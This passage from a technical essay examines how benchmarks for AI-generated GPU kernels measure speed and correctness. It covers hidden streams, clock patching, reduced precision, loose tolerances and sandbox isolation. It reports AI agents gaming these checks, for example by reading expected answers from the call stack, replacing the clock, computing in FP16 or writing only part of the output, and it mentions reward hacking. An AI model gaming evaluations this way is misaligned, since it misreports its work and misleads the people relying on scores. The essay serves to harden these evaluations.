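$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j\,y_{i_j}$$

Here $y$ is the output, $i_j$ are the sampled positions, $w_j$ are random weights, and $s$ is the number of samples. The GPU computes this sum in the same stream as the candidate's work, so the CPU doesn't have to wait. At the end of the 15 calls, the harness computes the sum again with the same positions and weights. If the two sums differ, the output changed after the call returned. In G-structure's test, this check raised the measured time by 13.9%, to about 26.6 microseconds.

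The harness doesn't need to fingerprint every call. If the submission fills 14 of its 15 outputs late, one randomly chosen call exposes it 93% of the time, and two different calls always do. Delaying a small part of one output is harder to catch. If 1% of the array arrives late, 256 random samples all miss it about 8% of the time, while 1,024 samples miss it about once in 30,000. (G-structure suggested a range of 256 to 1,024 samples and two separate sums.)

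Waiting and checking after every call ensures that each output was correct before the next call began, while fingerprinting shows only that the sampled values did not change between the two readings. A harness that uses fingerprinting therefore still needs a correctness check. Fingerprinting also assumes that the candidate's work is on the main stream, and G-structure suggested banning other streams. If inputs repeat, fingerprinting can miss late work, because an array that still holds an earlier correct answer won't change when the candidate fills it.

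Neither repair catches a candidate that does the work early. Suppose it already has all 15 inputs and computes all the answers in the first call. Every output is correct when its call returns and never changes afterwards. Timing the calls separately doesn't help either, because one call of 72.51 microseconds and 14 of nearly zero still average about 4.83.

So the harness has to withhold each input until the previous call is finished. It can copy each one into place just before its launch, as PyGPUBench does. It could also make each input depend on the previous output, as in a neural network. A small GPU program between calls could read values from across the last output and use them to alter the next input. The candidate then couldn't start call 8 before it had finished call 7, and the CPU wouldn't have to wait between them. The alteration would have to affect the whole input, or the candidate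 could compute most of the answer in advance. It would also take time and bring data into the cache, so the harness would have to alter the reference's inputs in the same way.

### Checking the output at once

Work done after the clock stops helps a candidate only if it finishes before the harness checks the output. PyGPUBench tries to make the time between the clock stopping and the check as short as possible. It uses a CUDA feature that lets the checking kernel start on the GPU while the last parts of the candidate's kernel finish. This may slow the candidate slightly, because the two kernels briefly compete for memory bandwidth.

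The checker also reads the blocks of the output in random order. If it read them in order, a candidate could finish the first blocks on time and let a hidden stream write the later ones just before the checker got to them. In random order, the checker is likely to reach an unfinished block early. If a tenth of the blocks are late, there is about a 12% chance that none of them is among the first 20 it reads.

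For larger outputs, it is simpler to copy the array on the main stream immediately after `stop` and compare the copy with the reference later. A thread or hidden stream can then keep writing to the original without affecting the comparison. A very fast candidate could still finish writing during the copy, but it has much less time than a slow reference run would allow.

A hidden kernel left over from an earlier call could also start work on the new input too early, while PyGPUBench is clearing the L2 cache just before a launch. PyGPUBench therefore puts wrong values in randomly chosen positions of the input and corrects them only after clearing the cache, so a kernel that starts early gets bad data. The corrected values do end up in the cache, but they make up less than 1% of the input, which the developers consider acceptable.

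### Clocks that cover every stream

SOL-ExecBench has since switched to timing kernels with CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, according to doubleAI's post *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026). doubleAI's own kernel optimizer competes on the benchmark. CUPTI traces record the start and end times of each kernel on every GPU stream, so the 2-millisecond kernel in the earlier example is measured as 2 milliseconds even if the main stream is empty.

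The harness still has to turn the trace into one number. If two 10-microsecond kernels run at the same time, their durations add up to 20 microseconds, but the user waits only 10. Measuring from the first start to the last end gives the correct 10 and lets honest candidates benefit from using several streams. It also includes the gaps between kernels, when a candidate might be computing on the CPU, which a sum of durations would miss. It still leaves out CPU work done before the first kernel starts, so *CANN Bench* requires candidates to keep the computation on the device.

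The harness can cross-check GPU timings with an ordinary CPU clock, started before the call and stopped after the whole GPU has finished. *NVBench*, NVIDIA's library for benchmarking kernels, reports both times side by side. In an example from its documentation, the CPU time is 0.268 milliseconds and the GPU time is 0.262. For the kernel on the second stream, the CPU clock would show about 2 milliseconds and the GPU events only a few microseconds. This comparison is less sensitive for very short kernels, where launching and waiting can take longer than the hidden work, and it misses a thread that launches its kernel after the wait.

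*RealisticTritonBench* puts the clock in a separate program that sends requests to a complete AI system and waits for the response. It measures the time to the first token and the average time for each later one. Work on any thread, stream or process either delays the response or finishes too late to be used, in which case the model's accuracy will probably drop. Because the clock runs in another process, the candidate can't patch it.

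The drawback is that one kernel may account for very little of the total response time. If a kernel takes 2% of that time, making it twice as fast saves only 1%. The benchmark's measurements varied by about 1% between runs, so a single comparison could easily miss the improvement. This kind of clock is therefore better for confirming that a finished kernel helps than for guiding a search through thousands of small changes.

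### Timing errors without cheating

Timings can also be wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, Arellano describes a case that Wafer found in its own harness. The harness timed the reference, compiled the candidate, then timed it. Compiling took about 30 seconds, during which the operating system moved the harness to a different CPU core. The new core's cache did not yet hold the data needed to launch kernels, so the candidate's first launches were slow.

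In a test on a B200, the reference took 16.39 microseconds. The candidate took 23.64 microseconds with no warm-up calls and 18.45 after ten. Without a warm-up it looked 44% slower than the reference, but the real difference was about 13%. (Arellano describes the warmed-up candidate as 12% faster, but it was slower according to the published times.) Keeping the program on one core during compilation reduced the candidate's time without a warm-up to 18.89 microseconds.

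Wafer's benchmark already made 500 warm-up calls, enough to remove the effect. It followed a convention from Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026), a release of a library for writing kernels. The convention is to make 500 warm-up calls and 100 timed ones, and to clear the L2 cache. Wafer now fixes the CPU core as well and makes 5,000 warm-up calls by default.

Other leftover machine state can favour either the reference or the candidate. If the reference runs first, it may leave data in the cache that speeds up the candidate. GPUs also change their clock frequency with temperature and power use, so the same kernel may run faster on a cool chip than after an hour of heavy work. SOL-ExecBench locks its B200s at 1,500 megahertz, which makes results easier to compare, though kernels may run at a different speed in normal use. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel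 Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin name work left over from a previous run as a common reason for implausibly fast results.

Li and colleagues took unusual care over noise when training CUDA-L1:

- Each evaluation had a GPU to itself, because timings on shared GPUs varied much more, even when the GPUs seemed lightly used.
- Each round ran both the reference and the candidate, in random order.
- Rounds continued for 30 minutes, which gave between tens of thousands and a million measurements.
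- The harness divided the measurements into seven groups, discarded the evaluation if the groups disagreed too much, and otherwise took the median of their averages.
- If a speedup exceeded 3×, or was more than twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type had to reproduce it to within 10%.

Testing 1,000 versions of a kernel this way, for half an hour each, takes 500 GPU-hours. The method also doesn't help with hidden streams, because a kernel that hides its work gets nearly the same false time in every round and on every GPU.

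That difference helps separate honest errors from exploits. An error caused by machine state should shrink or change when the harness adds warm-up calls, reverses the order or moves to another GPU. If a false time survives these changes but disappears when the harness waits for every stream or withholds the next input, that suggests the clock misses some of the work. This doesn't prove intent, as the empty CUDA graph shows.

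Noise can also inflate a search's best score, even when the agent exploits no flaw. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 equally fast versions of a kernel, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1%. The best score will typically look about 3% faster than the true speed. *NVBench* warns users when the noise in a measurement is above a threshold (0.5% in the example), but a measurement with less noise can still rank first by chance. Timing the top-scoring versions again and ranking them only on the new results corrects for this.

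During training, a single bad measurement can mislead the model before anyone can repeat it. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes limiting the effect by clipping rewards more than 1.5 standard deviations from the recent average, and CUDA-L1 uses a similar limit. Clipping works well against rare timing glitches, but an exploit that succeeds every time still earns an above-average reward until it becomes the norm, so the model can still learn it, perhaps more slowly.

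## Reduced precision and the size of the tolerance

A kernel can also get a real, correctly timed speedup by computing in a smaller number format. Lin and colleagues saw agents compute FP32 problems in FP16 and convert the results back to FP32, so the output arrays looked normal. Whether such a kernel passes depends on the tolerance.

The usual test, which PyTorch provides as `allclose`, accepts an output entry $o$ if

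$$|o - r| \le \mathrm{atol} + \mathrm{rtol}\times|r|$$

where $r$ is the reference's value for that entry. The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every entry, while the relative part grows with the size of the answer. Every entry in the array has to pass.

Some tolerance is unavoidable because the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, each addition rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU kernel splits a long sum among many threads, and the fastest way to split it depends on the chip and the input's shape.

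The right tolerance is hard to set in advance. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers being added, but rtol bases its allowance on their total. When large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the total is small but the errors can still be large. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, points out that a correct kernel's relative error has no upper limit in such cases.

### A dot product in FP16 and BF16

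If each output entry of a matrix multiplication is the dot product of 4,096 pairs of standard normal numbers, the entries have a typical size of √4,096, or 64, because each product has a variance of 1. The outputs of two correct FP32 kernels that add the products in different orders will typically differ by about 0.0001.

Now suppose a candidate rounds the inputs to FP16, then multiplies and adds in FP32. Rounding changes a typical input by about 0.0002. Each product picks up one such error from each of its two factors, and because the errors are random they partly cancel in the sum:

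$$\sqrt{4096}\times\sqrt{2}\times 0.0002 \approx 0.02$$

BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16, so its errors are eight times as large, or about 0.15. With atol and rtol both at 0.01, the test treats these errors as follows.

| Size of correct answer | Allowed error | FP16 error of 0.02 | BF16 error of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | fails | fails |
| 5 | 0.06 | passes | fails |
| 20 | 0.21 | passes | passes |
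| 64 | 0.65 | passes | passes |

Over the whole distribution, about 99% of the FP16 entries and about 86% of the BF16 entries pass. A harness meant for FP32 accepts most of them because it allows an error of 0.65 on a typical entry, which is more than 30 times the FP16 error and thousands of times the difference between the outputs of legitimate FP32 kernels.

`allclose` would still reject both candidates on a large matrix because the few entries near zero fail. But some harnesses require only a certain share of the entries to match, which can remove this protection. SOL-ExecBench stores such a share for each workload, and a requirement of 99% would narrowly admit the FP16 kernel.

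The choice of inputs can also prevent a test from detecting reduced precision. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *KernelBench-Verified* that KernelBench's standard inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The products are then all positive, so every output is close to 1,024. The test allows an error of about 10 in each output, while rounding the inputs to FP16 causes errors of about 0.006. Even a kernel that stored its output in BF16 would pass, although neighbouring BF16 numbers around 1,024 are 4 to 8 apart.

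KernelBench has since tightened its FP32 tolerance to 0.0001, according to *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026). On the all-positive inputs, this tolerance still allows an error of 0.1, so the FP16 kernel passes easily. On normal inputs, it would reject some genuine FP32 kernels, because an entry near zero may be off by only 0.0001, and reordering the additions can change it by about that much.

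*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much KernelBench's check misses. The researchers planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 problems and kept the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose. With a tolerance of 0.01, the official five random inputs missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and 78.6% of the 271 precision faults, such as keeping a running total in FP16. These percentages depend on which faults the researchers planted, but the gap is too large for that choice alone to explain.

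### Tasks that a wrong answer can pass

An array of zeros passes some tasks because their correct outputs are smaller than the tolerance, as in Wafer's softmax case. One KernelBench task applies a softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct entry is 0.0000025, and a tolerance of 0.01 is 4,000 times as large. Agarwal and colleagues tried zeros on the first 60 single-operation tasks. The zeros passed four tasks at the BF16 tolerance of 0.01, and two even at the FP32 tolerance of 0.0001.

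Two kernels in that study had benefited from this before anyone noticed, though neither came from a model trained on its own scores. One applied the softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The team treated that kernel as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283×.

METR had removed tasks like these from its modified KernelBench in early 2025. It reported removing 45 of the 250 tasks, though the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab later gave the number as 43. METR dropped a task if:

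- all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors are likely to dominate
- its outputs varied too little from one random seed to another, so that a stored answer could pass
- its outputs were nearly uniform along an axis of the array, which makes them unrealistically easy to compute.

One kind of flagged task subtracts 2 from its input, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs between 0 and 1, the answer is always zero. Averages over large arrays cause a similar problem. The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a kernel can return 0.5 without reading them. METR fixed some of these tasks by also randomizing the spread of the inputs, so that the answer depended on them.

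The Stanford lab was more reluctant to delete tasks. It kept flagged operations that real models use, repaired others, and replaced a task only if no repair was possible. Some tasks multiplied their inputs by a constant that shrank the outputs to almost zero. Others had steps that cancelled out, such as a softmax applied after an average reduced everything to a single number, which always gives 1. The lab reordered such steps and restored missing layers. It replaced two single-operation tasks, one that computed a product of many numbers and one that computed a loss based on cosine similarity.

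The repairs missed some flawed tasks. Zhang and colleagues excluded three more in 2026 because the correct output of each is zero for any input, and the softmax task remains.

A benchmark's owner can screen for this automatically by deliberately submitting wrong answers: zeros, the average output, and the correct output for a different input. If any of them passes, the task or its tolerance needs changing. SOL-ExecBench does part of this when it tests a candidate. It rejects an all-zero output if the reference's output isn't trivial. The kernel that wrote 0.3% of its output would pass that check.

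### Measuring the error against a better reference

A low-precision reference can be less accurate than the kernel it is used to check. Shi gives an example from Liger-Kernel, a library of kernels for training language models. For one entry, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a 64-bit reference gave 0.00146491. PyTorch's BF16 version gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the accurate kernel failed a comparison with PyTorch. Across Shi's tests, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct Liger runs, often for this reason. Du and colleagues also found two KernelBench tasks where the official reference fails the benchmark's tolerance when compared with a 64-bit version of itself.

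With a 64-bit reference (FP64), the harness can measure the candidate's error and compare it with that of an honest baseline, such as PyTorch running in the declared format:

$$E(y) = \frac{\lVert y - y_{64}\rVert}{\lVert y_{64}\rVert}, \qquad E(\text{candidate}) \le k\,E(\text{baseline})$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, and k might be 2. In the dot product example with normal inputs, the FP16 kernel's error is more than 200 times that of an FP32 baseline, so it clearly fails. An output of all zeros always has an error of 1, however small the correct answers are.

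This measure can hide a few bad entries among many good ones. If one entry in 10,000 is missing, E is only about 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues use the same kind of measure with a fixed limit of 0.02 for BF16, so they add a limit on the largest single error. They also check how much of the output the kernel wrote.

Some operations have identities that a harness can check without a reference. The rows of a softmax must sum to 1, which would have exposed the kernel whose rows summed to 384. But a kernel that fills each row of n elements with 1/n would also pass, so this can't be the only check. For a matrix product C = AB, the harness can pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv) in FP64. With 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiply-and-add steps, compared with 69 billion for the full product. The size of the difference between Cv and A(Bv) also roughly indicates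 the precision the kernel used.

Badly scaled inputs can reveal which format a kernel used. FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, so an input of 100,000 becomes infinity. BF16 and TF32 have a wider range and can handle an input of that size, but they lose small differences between large numbers. Suppose a normalization kernel gets rows of numbers near 1,000 that differ by about 1. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just below 1,000 are 4 apart, so rounding the inputs destroys most of the variation the kernel is supposed to rescale.

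Extreme inputs can also make correct kernels fail. When Du and colleagues scaled mixed positive and negative inputs by 300, a correct FP32 kernel exceeded KernelBench's tolerance because the positive and negative terms largely cancelled in the output but their rounding errors remained. The harness should run an independent correct kernel on each extreme input and discard any input on which that kernel fails.

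### SOL-ExecBench's tolerances

SOL-ExecBench sets a separate tolerance for each workload. For BF16 and FP32 problems, Lin and colleagues ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, found the absolute tolerance it needed, and multiplied that by 1.25. The benchmark compares kernels in lower-precision formats with NVIDIA's matrix library or, where that isn't available, with an FP32 reference.

This is much better than using 0.01 for everything, but the result holds only for inputs like those used in the calibration. Shi found that correct versions of one normalization kernel needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on normal inputs and 0.125 on rows of values close to zero. A 1.25× margin is far too small to cover that 20-fold difference. Shi also tried setting the tolerance to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of earlier errors, but this rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, depending on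 the library.

Shi's tool, numoracle, computes a separate tolerance for each entry from the input. The tester writes the reference as a short program that states which format each step rounds to. The tool runs this program in FP64 and tracks how far rounding could have moved each value. It gave no false alarms on 33,960 runs of correct kernels and found 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed-tolerance methods found between 59 and 83. Checking typically took about 83 times as long as running the kernel, but this was only 5 to 14 milliseconds for the Liger kernels, which seems acceptable for a search that tests thousands of candidates.

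In a May 2026 post, doubleAI examined SOL-ExecBench's correctness checks and observed that most of the harness's engineering protects the timing. It noted that its own optimizer, WarpSpeed, and a rival system from the coding company Cursor had both optimized against these checks. Any weakness in them could have inflated both companies' scores. doubleAI has a commercial interest in how people read those scores. In the same post, it reports that WarpSpeed beat NVIDIA's baselines on 90% of the problems, compared with 63% for Cursor's system, and attributes Cursor's largest win over WarpSpeed to reward hacking.

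Under the published design, a kernel can pass with some of its output wrong because only a required share of entries must match, and the calibration covers only the inputs that the team tried. By October 30, the leaderboard was using version 1.1 of the evaluation software, according to *ForgeKernel* (2026), so scores from May and October may not be comparable.

### Is lower precision cheating?

Lin and colleagues list computing in lower precision among the exploits they found, but they permit it if the input and output formats match and the result meets tight tolerances. They reason that some problems don't need all 32 bits. Many users would agree, since people routinely run AI models in BF16 and would welcome a faster kernel whose errors they can't detect.

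Others want benchmarks to enforce the declared format. The AI company Turing says a kernel's speedup must not come from reduced precision. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, count a kernel as faulty if it keeps a running total in FP16 where the reference uses FP32. They also looked for faults that would be errors at any tolerance, such as returning an ordinary number where the right answer is NaN. Of 2,638 kernels that another system's harness had accepted, 39.5% had faults of this kind, so agreeing on a tolerance will solve only part of the problem.

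Zhang and colleagues avoid the argument by letting the baseline use lower precision too. PyTorch users can turn on TF32 with one line of code, so a kernel that only does the same shouldn't get credit for a speedup. With TF32 in the baseline and stricter correctness tests, the average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. On KernelBench's short sequences of operations, changing the baseline alone lowered the model's average speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×.

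This makes the speed comparison fairer, but it doesn't protect a user who needs FP32 accuracy. It also leaves agents a reason to reduce precision further, because an H100 multiplies matrices about twice as fast in FP16 as in TF32.

Enforcing a number format is harder than declaring one. *KernelOPT* (2026) describes a search that sped up 70 tasks and reports that in 16 of them, the generated source code used FP16 or BF16 inputs for matrix products or allowed TF32, even though the kernels had passed the numerical tests. Source code doesn't always show which format a kernel uses, because the kernel can leave the choice to Triton's default settings. The compiled program is better evidence because its matrix instructions specify their formats.

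A strict rule about formats can also reject accurate kernels. For example, a kernel can split each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers, multiply the pieces and add up the results, which recovers nearly all the accuracy of FP32. A rule against BF16 inputs would reject this kernel, even though comparing its output with an FP64 result would show that it is accurate enough.

### A kernel used in training

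Both positions are harder to defend in training, because the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a kernel adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 at every step and stores the result in BF16. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.008, so each result rounds back to 1. After 1,000 steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1.

A harness that tests one call finds an error of 0.001, well within the 0.02 that the 0.01 tolerances allow. Tightening both tolerances to 0.0001 reduces the allowance to 0.0002 and catches the fault. But if the kernel is supposed to add only 0.0001 per step, the error passes again and the weight still never moves. It therefore isn't safe here to permit every format that meets a tight tolerance, unless the tolerance accounts for the number of steps that will follow.

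Requiring FP32 weights solves this problem, since neighbouring FP32 numbers near 1 are only about 0.0000001 apart. But a kernel that uses the declared format can still introduce bias by cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, which always moves the result toward zero. Over 10,000 steps, random errors of a given size grow about 100-fold because they partly cancel, while errors in one direction grow 10,000-fold. Shi planted 11 such faults in Liger kernels. The best fixed-tolerance method caught three, and numoracle caught all 11.

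Real training kernels have had precision bugs that ordinary tests missed. Liger's layer normalization saved each row's mean and spread in the input's lower precision and later used them to compute gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights). The project fixed this in September 2026. When Shi replayed the project's earlier test on 20 inputs, it missed the bug every time.

Small discrepancies can stop a model from learning. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* examines how a BF16 mismatch in this reinforcement learning library, between the code that generates text and the code that trains on it, corrupts the gradient and prevents training from converging. METR notes that in real applications, engineers also judge kernels by training stability and the performance of the whole model. Shah and Shrestha checked their own training kernel against an FP64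 reference and then trained five models with it.

A harness can also test for bias directly. It subtracts the FP64 answer from each output, records whether the error is toward zero or away from it, and averages the signed errors. Over a million outputs, independent random errors average out to about a thousandth of their typical size, so even a bias of 1% of that size is detectable. The limit on the average can't be zero, because some legitimate kernels are slightly biased too. On both GPUs that Shi tested, sums on the matrix units were biased toward zero.

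For a training kernel, the contract might therefore say:

```
reference:  FP64
error:      at most twice that of PyTorch in FP32
bias:       no larger than that of PyTorch in FP32, plus sampling noise
state:      weights and saved statistics stay in FP32
repeats:    also compare the weights after 1,000 consecutive steps
```

A contract for a kernel used only to serve a finished model could drop the last two lines and base the error limit on PyTorch in BF16, if users run the model in that format. The agent could then use any arithmetic that stays within the limit.

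## How far isolation can go

An error limit protects users only if the candidate can't read the reference's output or change the comparison. In many of the cases so far, the candidate could do this because it shared a process with the harness. o3's code found the expected answer on the call stack, other agents replaced the clock, and Twinkle's solver kept its answers from one call to the next. Isolation prevents the candidate from reaching the answers, the clock or anything left over from its own earlier calls.

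### Five levels of separation

The costs in this table are rough, and vary a lot between systems.

| Level | What the candidate can no longer reach | What it may still share | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | Almost nothing | All memory in the process, including the answers and the clock | Under a microsecond |
| New process | The memory of other programs | Files, network, GPU | Up to a few seconds |
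| Container | Most files, the network, other processes | The operating system and the GPU driver | Slightly more than a process |
| Separate machine | The harness's operating system | Whatever the harness sends it, and any disk or GPU that someone used before | A minute or more |
| Hardware reset | Old contents of GPU memory and caches | Disks, firmware, a warm chip | Seconds to minutes |

Python makes the first level especially weak, since a function can inspect and change almost anything in the process that calls it. Moving to a new process probably helps the most of any single step, because the processor then blocks access to the harness's memory.

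None of these isolation levels protects the score if the answers and the clock are on the candidate's side of the boundary. For example, running the whole harness in the same container as the candidate protects the host computer but makes the score no safer.

### How a contest judge runs a program

Programming contests have been running untrusted code for decades, and their judges come closest to full isolation. Many use a sandbox called isolate, whose design Mareš and Blackham (2012), in *A New Contest Sandbox*, describe. DOMjudge, an open-source contest system, has a sandbox of its own. A typical test goes like this:

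1. The judge compiles the contestant's source code. DOMjudge allows 30 seconds and 256 kilobytes of source.
2. It sets up a sandbox that contains the compiled program and little else.
3. It starts the program in a new process. The program reads the test from its standard input and prints its answer to its standard output.
4. The operating system counts the processor time and memory that the program uses, and the judge kills it if it goes over a limit.
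5. The program exits, and the judge compares what it printed with the expected answer, which was never in the sandbox.
6. The judge deletes the sandbox and starts a new process for the next test.

All three channels are closed. The program can't find the answer because the answer is stored elsewhere, and it can't patch the clock because the operating system controls it. Anything the program stored in memory is lost when it exits.

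isolate gets most of its strength from namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own private view of the system. A program in a sandbox may open a network connection, for example, but there is nothing for it to connect to. It sees only its own processes and a few directories, most of them read-only. When the first process in the group exits, Linux ends all the others, which Mareš and Blackham say is almost impossible to do reliably by other means. A GPU benchmark needs this too, since a background process that outlived its candidate could keep hold of GPU memory or slow down the next one.

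A second Linux feature, control groups, measures the total time and memory used by all the processes in the sandbox. Without it, a program could split its work among several processes and stay under the limit in each.

Isolation of this kind slows a program very little once it is running. Older sandboxes stopped the program at every request to the operating system so that a supervisor could inspect the request. In Mareš and Blackham's test, a program that made a million requests took 3.56 seconds both without a sandbox and in their sandbox, but 9.26 seconds in one of the older kind.

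### The IOI's in-process checker

Contest organizers have also tried the design that most GPU harnesses use. Since 2010, contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) have written functions instead of whole programs. The contest's own code calls these functions and checks what they return in the same process. Contestants don't have to deal with files, and function calls are fast enough for tasks with many exchanges between the two pieces of code.

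It also put the checking code within reach of the code it was checking. The organizers gave their internal functions names that were hard to guess, scrambled the input file and started each output file with a secret string. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) reports that some contestants cheated successfully anyway. Mareš considers it futile to keep patching such a design, because two machine-code programs in one process can't have a proper security boundary between them.

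His alternative keeps the convenient functions but moves the checking outside the sandbox. The code that shares a process with the contestant's program only passes messages to the checker through a pipe. For tasks that exchange too many messages for a pipe, he suggests a block of shared memory. In that case, the checker should copy the data before examining it, because the contestant's program could otherwise change a value between the check and its use.

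Contestants have a few hours and limited submissions, but an optimizing agent may have weeks and thousands of tries, so obscure names should protect a kernel benchmark even less than they protect a contest.

### What contest clocks get wrong

Contest clocks are safe from tampering but not very precise. Linux once estimated processor time by checking at regular ticks which program was running. A program that slept at each tick could run most of the time and appear to use almost no processor time. In 2007, Linux ended that trick by reading the hardware clock whenever it switches programs.

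Some timing error remains because programs on the same machine compete for caches and memory bandwidth. Mareš puts the random part at no more than a few tens of milliseconds. An error of 20 milliseconds is acceptable in a contest with a two-second time limit, where it amounts to 1%, but it is a thousand times the running time of a 20-microsecond kernel.

To make timings more repeatable, the *isolate* manual recommends tying the program to one processor core, fixing the processor's frequency and turning off swapping to disk. It also advises against running isolate inside a container, partly because other work on the same machine would affect the times. DOMjudge's administrators can go further and reserve a core that the operating system gives to nothing else.

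Tying a program to one core also keeps it from using the caches of several cores at once. Otherwise, a program whose data is slightly too big for one cache may get a lower measured time by splitting its work among threads on different cores, even though the judge adds up the time of all threads.

Dietrich and Kostka (2025), in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, say that keeping timing error to a few percent requires judging one program at a time on a physical machine, which wastes most of its cores. The Polish Olympiad in Informatics instead counts the instructions a program executes. The count is the same on any machine and hardly depends on what else is running. When the organizers re-judged old submissions this way in 2008, the results had a correlation above 0.998 with ordinary timings.

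Counting instructions wouldn't work for GPU kernels. An instruction count doesn't distinguish slow memory accesses from fast ones, as Dietrich and Kostka acknowledge, and much of the skill in writing a fast kernel is avoiding the slow ones. Two kernels with identical counts could differ several-fold in speed.

### A 20-microsecond kernel and a two-second start

A GPU harness that copied the contest judge exactly would start a new process for every call. Each process would have to start Python, load PyTorch and create a GPU context, which is the driver's record of the process's memory, streams and loaded code. If this takes two seconds, which is fairly typical, startup takes 100,000 times as long as running a 20-microsecond kernel. A hundred timed calls would take over three minutes for 2 milliseconds of GPU work, and testing 1,000 versions of a kernel would take about 56 hours. Using one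 process per version would reduce the total startup time to about 33 minutes.

The overhead of starting a new process is acceptable when checking a winning candidate. More compute doesn't remove the need for a warm-up call, though, and the candidate can save the result of that call and reuse it in the timed one. The harness therefore has to use a different input for the timed call.

The clock is harder to move out of the candidate's process. A stream belongs to one process's context, so a second process can't put timing events around the candidate's kernel. CUDA lets processes share events, but only events created with timing turned off. PyGPUBench therefore keeps its clock in the candidate's process.

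The harness could instead use an ordinary CPU clock in another process to measure the time between sending an input and receiving a message that the output is ready. The messages, the kernel launch and the wait for the GPU might together add 15 microseconds. Subtracting the average overhead would still leave an error, because the overhead varies, and a variation of 2 microseconds is 10% of the runtime of a 20-microsecond kernel.

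The same 15 microseconds add less than 1% to the time of a 2-millisecond kernel, so an outside clock is practical for long-running kernels. For short ones, the harness could send 100 inputs together and time the whole batch, but the candidate could then combine the calls, as the GPU MODE submission did with 15 calls. Sending the inputs one at a time prevents this but adds the overhead to every call again.

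A contest judge avoids this conflict because its tests run for seconds and it usually checks only whether a program stayed within a limit. A kernel leaderboard, however, may rank two entries whose times differ by less than a microsecond.

### PyGPUBench's compromise

PyGPUBench accepts that the clock must be near the candidate and moves as much as possible away from both:

1. A trusted Python process creates a temporary file for the results and starts a second process to do the benchmarking.
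2. The second process generates the inputs and expected outputs, and compiled code hides the inputs in GPU memory.
3. The benchmarking code unlinks the results file, which means that it deletes the file's name. On Linux, a program that already has a file open can keep using it after the name is gone, but nobody can open it again by name.
4. Only then does the candidate's code run.
5. The compiled loop copies each input into place just before its call, with under 1% of the values left wrong until it has cleared the cache.
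6. A checking kernel compares the output on the GPU, and the compiled code writes the results to the nameless file.
7. The trusted process, which has never run any of the candidate's code, reads the file.

The file is necessary because the candidate could change results returned as ordinary Python values. For the same reason, library users may load the submission only in the function that PyGPUBench calls to get the kernel.

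The design protects against tampering through Python but doesn't create the boundary that Mareš asks for. The loop, its timings and the open file still share an address space with the candidate, and PyGPUBench's developers concede that this leaves vulnerabilities. They assume that such attacks are too sophisticated for a language model. The IOI's organizers relied on a similar argument, but they had better grounds for it because their contestants were teenagers with a few hours.

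The expected outputs are also in the same process, because the checking kernel has to read them. This is a drawback of checking the output at once.

### Sending the answers the other way

Lin and colleagues isolated each submission instead. SOL-ExecBench compiles and runs every submission in its own subprocess and stops it after 300 seconds. One submission therefore can't affect the next by storing a false result in Python's memory or replacing a function. If a worker crashes or hangs, the harness discards it and starts another, while the remaining submissions continue on the other GPUs.

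The harness prepares the reference outputs separately, which keeps the reference's leftover memory away from the candidate. But it then sends these outputs to the worker that runs the candidate, so the answers cross the isolation boundary before the comparison.

They could stay where they are if the worker sent its output to a checker instead. Copying a 67-megabyte matrix from the GPU to the CPU takes a millisecond or two, and this happens after timing has ended. The two processes can also share a block of GPU memory, which avoids copying through the CPU. Either way, the worker should send a copy made right after the `stop` marker.

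Combining this with PyGPUBench's compiled loop gives the following layout:

```
trusted process:  makes inputs, computes answers, compares outputs
build sandbox:    compiles the candidate, with no inputs or answers in it
worker process:   runs the candidate and a compiled timing loop
sent to worker:   one input at a time
sent back:        a copy of the output, and the measured time
afterwards:       end all the worker's processes, delete its files,
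                  overwrite the GPU memory it used
```

The trusted process can check every output, but it relies on the worker for the measured time. It can check that time roughly against its own clock. If a kernel takes 2 milliseconds and the worker reports 0.02 milliseconds, 100 calls should have taken about 2 milliseconds according to the report, but the trusted process will have waited at least 200 milliseconds. For a 20-microsecond kernel, messages between the two processes take about as long as the work, so a false report of 10 microseconds would be hard to notice.

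### Files that outlive a process

Ending a process clears its memory but leaves the files it wrote, and the next process may load them. The problem is acute when the candidate is a change to a large program instead of a single function.

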